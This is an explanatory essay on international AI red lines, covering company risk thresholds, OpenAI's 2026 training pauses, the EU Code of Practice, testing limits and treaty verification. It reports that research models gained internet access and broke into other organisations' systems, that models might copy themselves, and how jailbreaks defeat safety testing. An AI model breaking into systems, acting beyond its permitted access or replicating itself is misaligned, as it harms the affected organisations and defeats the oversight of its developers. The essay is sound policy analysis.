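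Experts disagreed about whether the break-in crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if it did not, OpenAI had to explain "how this threshold works". Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe class of vulnerability. This disagreement strongly supports Segerie's complaint about measurement, and it concerns a threshold he had once recommended to Habryka.

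In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, at what it called "great cost", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). So the threshold contributed to a halt, even though it was vague. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In 2025 the company had said that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but by the time of the rewrite it could not rule out that Astra had.

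Anthropic took a different view that month, saying that its most capable models needed no pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Segerie accused it of "defecting" and asked for a pause, even a short, symbolic one. In a footnote, he conceded that Anthropic's policy of matching a competitor's precautions arguably did not apply yet. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic had paused training in its riskier environments.

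Another commenter guessed that OpenAI gave up little by pausing, because its training was producing misaligned models that would have made poor products. A third thought Anthropic would do more good by publishing a safety standard and letting outsiders check its compliance. Segerie replied that he would accept this, but that publishing a standard takes little sacrifice, whereas a pause takes some and builds political will. He is probably right about the politics, but the reply is odd because he had just been asking OpenAI for a published standard.

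That request came in *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, where Segerie called the company's rule for resuming development "completely circular". OpenAI must halt until its safeguards meet a Critical standard, which it has never published. Segerie searched company frameworks, the EU Code of Practice and the research literature, and found numbers fixed in advance for the danger that should trigger a halt, but almost none for the conditions for starting again. The main exception is a scale of security levels for protecting a model's weights from theft.

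From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, the company writes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. This was its longest full pause. OpenAI paused alone, and no regulator ordered it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals earlier in September, but agreement looked difficult, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

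This counts against the strong version of Segerie's argument, in which competition makes restraint impossible, but it is weaker evidence that restraint will last. The pause lasted eleven days, and OpenAI alone decided when to end it. Three days before the end, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. The proposal partly answered Segerie, though OpenAI was still writing the full framework and described proper safety cases as "aspirational". It is also hard for outsiders to judge how much OpenAI gave up by pausing. In September it was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, and a pause in training frees up chips.

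By late November, OpenAI was itself making much of the same argument as Segerie. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would agree on the limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. One reason OpenAI gives is that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

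Under OpenAI's proposal, labs would share thresholds, but the thresholds would not be enforced. The proposal also doesn't specify where the first threshold would be or what evidence would satisfy it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In a separate policy statement, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Habryka had suggested in 2025 that Altman wanted federal regulation to override the states. But in its policy statement, OpenAI also backed four California bills and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acts.

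### What the Code of Practice makes compulsory

The EU already has part of what Segerie is asking for. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Providers can voluntarily use the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet them and prove compliance another way.

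The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models, those that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Signatories must assess four named risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- cyberattack
- harmful manipulation

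They must also look for others that their model might pose.

Each signatory then decides how much of each risk is acceptable. It has to define measurable tiers of risk, justify them, include at least one tier that its models have not yet reached, and hold back or withdraw a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. Signatories must therefore set thresholds, which resolves half of Segerie's objection to the Seoul pledges, but they can still set them too high, and two signatories can set different thresholds for the same danger. OpenAI addresses these requirements in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its safety framework under Californian law. It still uses the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks.

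OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. No large Chinese developer was on the initial list.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the Code. It can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In principle it could also tell a company that its thresholds are too lax. Because these powers cover everyone who sells in the EU, a careful company is less likely to lose out there to a careless competitor, though the powers don't cover competitors that stay out of the EU market.

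### The AI Act's own bans

Article 5 of the AI Act is separate from the Code and much closer to a list of red lines. It prohibits certain practices whether or not a company has signed anything, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and using AI to infer emotions at work or school, among other things. A ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of people into fake nudes, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission.

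Article 5 and the Code treat manipulation differently, for example. Article 5 bans selling or using a system that deliberately manipulates people in ways that cause significant harm. The Code requires the developer of a powerful model to estimate how much harmful manipulation the model might enable and decide whether that is acceptable.

All of Article 5's prohibitions concern uses of AI, and some have exceptions. For example, police may use live facial recognition in public to look for a kidnapping victim. European law contains no red line for AI behaviour. A laboratory that built a system able to copy itself would have to assess and manage the risk, but it would not automatically have broken the law.

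### Segerie's part in the Code

Segerie contributed to all three rounds of drafting the Code and reports that the final text includes some of CeSIA's recommendations word for word. From 2026 to 2028 he is also an official evaluator for the EU's AI Office on harmful manipulation. CeSIA does this work with Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp, and concentrates on modelling how the harm could come about. Segerie therefore praises the Code as someone with a professional stake in its success.

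Segerie's published comments on the Code are brief, and most come in passing. He lists it among the things that have "moved the needle" on AI safety since 2023. In 2024 he suggested that testing AI models might do more harm than good, because no company had ever had to change its plans over a result. He changed his mind because the AI Act gave evaluations "teeth (at least on paper)". In 2026 he cited a count by Kunal Singh and Stephen Casper in which only one of 185 published evaluation findings about a named AI company had led to binding government action.

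Segerie points out that the Code, like the company frameworks, gives no figure for when a halted project may resume. After the Hugging Face break-in, he complained that the EU's rules on reporting such incidents were not yet enforceable, and that even once they were, the reports would not be public. He also argued that the AI Act does not cover models that a company uses only internally. This is broadly right, because the Act's duties apply to models that a provider puts on the EU market. Signatories to the Code are expected to manage risks while they are still developing a model for release, but the more capable of the two models in the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never meant to release.

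Segerie has responded to the differing thresholds by bringing the companies together. In March 2026 CeSIA and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, held a workshop in London where staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other laboratories compared their risk thresholds and discussed how to harmonise them. CeSIA has also published a paper with proposals, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. If the companies agreed on common thresholds, the Commission could hold every signatory to them without waiting for a treaty. But the thresholds would have to be strict enough to matter, and the companies setting them are the ones that would have to stop if they crossed them.

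## How a ban would be verified, enforced and negotiated

Even if every company adopted the same thresholds, someone else would have to check that they complied. The Global Call for AI Red Lines leaves the details to negotiators, but its organisers outline three levels of enforcement in the FAQ on its website.

A treaty would set the same rules everywhere, so that a company could not escape them by moving to a laxer country. Each government would write the treaty into its own law, license and audit advanced AI systems, and impose severe penalties for violations. An international technical body would develop common auditing methods and independently check that systems from any company or country stay within the red lines. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The organisers suggest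 that the existing network of government AI safety institutes could do some of this work.

Segerie thinks red lines are unlikely to hold without an inspection body. In *A CERN for AI is a distraction* (2026), he argues that states won't trust each other to respect limits unless an independent authority verifies compliance. He recalls that the team's last big hesitation in drafting the Global Call was over whether to ask for such an agency by name. They left the request out mainly because "IAEA for AI" sounded "technocratic and wonky" to non-specialists.

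IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, and they know which sites to visit because states must declare them. Inspectors enforcing a red line on AI behaviour would have a much harder job, because they would have to work out what a model might do. The IAEA cannot punish violations itself. It reports them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, so a similar agency for AI could expose a violation by either country but could not force it to stop.

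### The burden of proof

In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, Segerie and Russell put the burden of proof on developers rather than the regulator. Before releasing a system, a developer would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system will stay within the red line. A developer without a convincing case would have to go "back to the drawing board".

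They say the developers of today's large language models "probably" cannot make such a case. One reason is that nobody understands the models' internal workings well enough to support a high-confidence claim about what they will do. The other is that a better understanding would probably show that the models do cross the lines, because they learn largely by imitating people, who don't always behave safely.

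Segerie and Russell also argue that ordinary statistical testing is not enough. They give no figures, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a model breaks a rule in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of it passing $n$ independent trials without a failure would be $0.9999^n$. The regulator needs that chance to be 5% or less:

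$$0.9999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 30{,}000.$$

A developer can easily run 30,000 short question-and-answer tests, though 30,000 long tasks on a computer would cost far more. But a failure rate just under 1 in 10,000 is still high for a popular product, because a model that received a million dangerous requests a year could comply with almost a hundred of them. To demonstrate the one-in-a-billion rate that aviation regulators use for catastrophic failures, a developer would need about three billion trials without a failure.

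The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will get in use. Attackers break both assumptions because they search for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and reuse and share the ones they find. A model could pass all 30,000 trials and then fail almost every time against a single prompt that the testers never tried, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't help.

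### Whether this amounts to a moratorium

Taken literally, the rule would be a moratorium on releasing many language models. In one of the article's examples, an AI system must never claim to be a real person, even when a user tries to make it do so. Users can get almost any chatbot to make this claim, so a strict regulator would have to take nearly all of them off the market.

For the most dangerous abilities, the ban would fall only on the most capable models, because a model too weak to help design a pathogen satisfies a red line on bioweapons without any safeguards. The ban would last until developers could make a convincing safety case or regulators accepted weaker evidence. The article's rule applies before deployment, so companies could continue training, but the campaign's red line on self-replication also covers development.

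Segerie and Russell accept much of this. They say developers may need new kinds of AI whose safety can be verified by design, and they compare this to nuclear power, where an operator must meet the required failure rate even if nobody yet knows how to build a plant that does. This is a good argument about who should bear the risk, but the history is less accurate. The US nuclear regulator adopted its numerical safety goals in 1986, when about a hundred American reactors were already running. Before that it relied mainly on engineering rules, which it tightened as it learned. AI regulators could similarly license systems on the best available evidence and raise the standard over time, but this would be a much weaker rule than the one in the article.

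Segerie and Russell's rule could halt the release of the most capable language models, but they never call it a moratorium. In his essay on a CERN for AI, Segerie tells people who want to reduce AI risks to "say it, and don't play 4D chess". By that standard, he and Russell should have stated that effect plainly.

### Limiting computing power instead

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, avoids much of this difficulty by limiting the computing used to train a model. It would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. It would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

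A rough calculation shows how these two limits work together. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen of them would reach the training limit after

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

or about five years. A developer who wanted to break the limit sooner would need a cluster large enough to come under monitoring. Inspectors could count chips and check what they were used for, without having to predict how the resulting model would behave.

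However, computing power is only loosely related to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year. The draft therefore also restricts some research, which is much harder to inspect. In October, Anthropic warned that some models might soon copy themselves. Those models were small enough to train within the limit. The limit would also stop many large models that are harmless.

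The two approaches could work together, with computing power determining whom to inspect and red lines determining what to look for. The EU's Code of Practice already works roughly this way.

### What rival states could check together

Inspectors would need methods that both the United States and China trusted. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* considers where such rivals could safely work together. Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues, including Segerie and Bengio, wrote the paper for the 2025 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing. For each area of research, they asked whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

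They concluded that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. This makes sense because a method for confirming what a data centre has been doing is only useful if the other side believes the result, so both sides gain from building it together. Joint tests for dangerous abilities would be riskier, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may teach the other side how to get that help.

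This gives negotiators useful work to do before they agree on any red lines. But developing an inspection method with a rival is easier than letting the rival's inspectors into your data centres.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the question of force

The campaign's FAQ cites the Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 during the Cold War and in force since 1975, as proof that rivals can cooperate. A reader of the launch post called it a bad example because it had no verification measures and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme right after signing. Some former Soviet biologists later said intelligence officers had hinted that the Americans were probably cheating too, since a treaty without verification otherwise made little sense.

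Segerie replied that the team knew this history, which was why the Global Call asks for verification and enforcement. He thought an IAEA-like agency able to inspect AI companies would already "help tremendously", and said he would see whether the FAQ could include a caveat. The organisers have since added to the list the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The list still includes the biological treaty without a caveat.

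Segerie's reply is right about what a treaty needs, and the chemical weapons treaty is a much better precedent, but a country may not declare all its weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but international investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin again in 2017. A copy of a model's weights would be easier to hide than a chemical weapon.

David Manheim, a researcher on AI policy, objects that red lines mean little without force behind them. The three levels of enforcement give only a partial answer. A government can fine a company or revoke its licence, but the organisers don't explain what would happen if the government itself broke the treaty or never joined. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty addresses this by allowing member states to sabotage or destroy dangerous AI facilities as a last resort. That makes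 the threat of enforcement more credible, but it also makes the treaty harder for governments to sign and could start the kind of conflict the treaty is supposed to prevent.

A milder option is for members to refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stay outside, but this would work only if the countries that control the chip supply were members. The campaign's other precedents, the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, are less reassuring because smaller states negotiated both without the largest military powers, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. A similar AI treaty might establish a norm, but it would not bind most of the leading developers if the United States and China stayed out.

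### Segerie's case against a "CERN for AI"

Another proposal is for governments to build AI together, as they jointly run the particle physics laboratory CERN. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a centre that would give leading researchers world-class resources to develop AI "people can trust".

Segerie considers the idea a distraction. He thinks the politically realistic version is a new European laboratory trying to catch up with the leaders, which would do little for safety. A version that paused AI development and merged the leading companies into a single project would help, and he would support it, but he doubts their chief executives could set aside their egos. He thinks the main obstacle is a lack of enforcement and political will, so he would rather have a treaty with red lines now, followed by an inspection agency.

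He claims that nuclear governance developed in this order, which is half right. States founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty later gave the agency much broader inspection duties. His other examples fit better. The EU passed the AI Act before settling every technical threshold, and states gradually strengthened their controls on ozone-depleting chemicals after agreeing on a general framework.

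Segerie's own article with Russell raises a harder problem for him. If developers cannot show that their models are safe because nobody knows how, the lack of research is an obstacle too. A joint laboratory that worked only on verification and provably safe AI would help developers meet the burden of proof. Segerie could answer that companies will not pay for this research until regulators demand the results. This is plausible, but it is a reason to set up the laboratory and have regulators demand results at the same time.

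### The case for working from inside

Segerie's strategy depends on access to officials. When Habryka criticised a vague red line that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed, Segerie replied that Guterres knew little about AI but wanted to do good, and that the campaign should help direct that energy. A supporter of the Global Call liked that it let officials decide where to draw the lines, and thought a mass movement would be harder to control. Another reader disagreed, arguing that change has to come "from the streets and the homes", because people who rely on AI products will keep funding the race whatever governments sign.

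France is the best evidence for the insider approach. In September 2026 it brought the loss of control over AI to the Security Council. A commenter who remembered the dismissive attitude to safety at the Paris summit of February 2025 congratulated Segerie, who called the move a team effort that went well beyond CeSIA. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gives a more direct cause in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), writing that France called the meeting because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer.

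Both explanations may be right. Segerie argues that an incident leads to regulation only if someone is ready to use it, and CeSIA had prepared a plan for such an incident and activated it after the Hugging Face break-in. But the approach has had much less success in the United States. CeSIA analysed nearly 200,000 public documents from 19 countries and international organisations and found that politicians discussed international cooperation most in China, Britain, France and the Netherlands, and much less in the United States.

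### From the 2025 launch to the summer of 2026

On 24 September 2025, the Security Council held its first debate on AI since the launch. Guterres renewed his call for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that kill without human control, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Segerie says that almost every country supported some kind of red line, but that the United States rejected "centralized" global governance of AI.

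There was less agreement than this suggests. The Chinese and French statements that Segerie quotes both concern autonomous weapons, which Habryka considered largely irrelevant to catastrophic risk. Guterres also wanted AI never to lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Habryka pointed out that existing models already lowered them slightly, so a literal reading would ban all AI development immediately. Segerie replied that the campaign had not proposed this red line.

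Autonomous weapons also show how slow such negotiations can be. A UN expert group in Geneva has discussed them for more than a decade, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and supporters of a treaty have recently turned to the General Assembly. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so one state can block them. The technology is already in use. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) cites Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan, who said that a Russian drone chose its own target and killed three Ukrainians in August 2026.

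Within six months of its launch, the red lines campaign held six workshops, first in New York and then in London, Singapore, Delhi and Paris. Officials from Brazil, India, Japan, the EU and elsewhere took part, alongside researchers from AI companies. The organisers had hoped that governments would endorse the first red lines at the India summit in February 2026, but they report holding only a workshop there. At the summit, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an agency like the IAEA, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could imagine a worldwide treaty with enforcement.

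The next opportunity was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. The organisers wanted its outcome document to include clear and verifiable red lines. But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and its chairs' summaries are not binding. France, which chaired the G7 group of rich democracies in 2026, had named AI safety as a priority in February. Later declarations cite the G7's meeting on AI in Evian as groundwork, but the meeting did not produce a ban.

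### The autumn of 2026

Governments moved faster after the summer's break-ins. On 21 September, the Finnish president and Norwegian prime minister published a joint appeal, which 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined by its launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia signed. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and France did not (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*).

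France held its Security Council meeting two days later. CeSIA called it the first time the Council had treated loss of control over AI as a matter of international peace and security. Barrot compared AI to the early atomic age and called for regulation. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards to measure capabilities and risks. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for verifying what models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). His proposal is close to Segerie's, and starting with a single ban might avoid some problems with the campaign's longer list.

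The main obstacle was the same as in 2025. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to create new global governance. Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that Russia wanted each state to set its own controls, while China called for balancing development and security. Outside the Council, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Such notification would be useful, but it is a much smaller commitment than a ban on what causes the incidents.

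The most detailed text came from Paris on 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, though early reports counted six countries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed too. Signatories promised common evaluation methods, a public repository of results and better incident reporting. Developers also promised a way to stop any model "within their control", even one still in training or used only in-house.

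The shutdown promise resembles the campaign's termination principle, but the phrase "within their control" excludes copies of open models that other people run. The declaration also asks developers to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate". Stanciuc reported that CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

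A UN special summit on AI safety followed in Barbados on 23 November. The Finnish ministry said the summit's main message was that AI should be human-centric and well governed, as reported in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

### Whether anyone met the deadline

As of 5 December 2026, no agreement meets the Global Call's deadline. The Paris declaration comes closest in timing and subject, but it prohibits nothing and has no independent enforcement. It doesn't meet the campaign's easier goal either, because its signatories did not open talks on a binding treaty.

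Two older agreements come closer in some respects. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty, but it lets each country decide whether any uses need banning. The US and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is a red line between the two main rivals, but they set up no way to verify it.

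The next attempt may come in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies, which includes the United States, China and Russia. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of the agenda and seek a single set of global safety standards.
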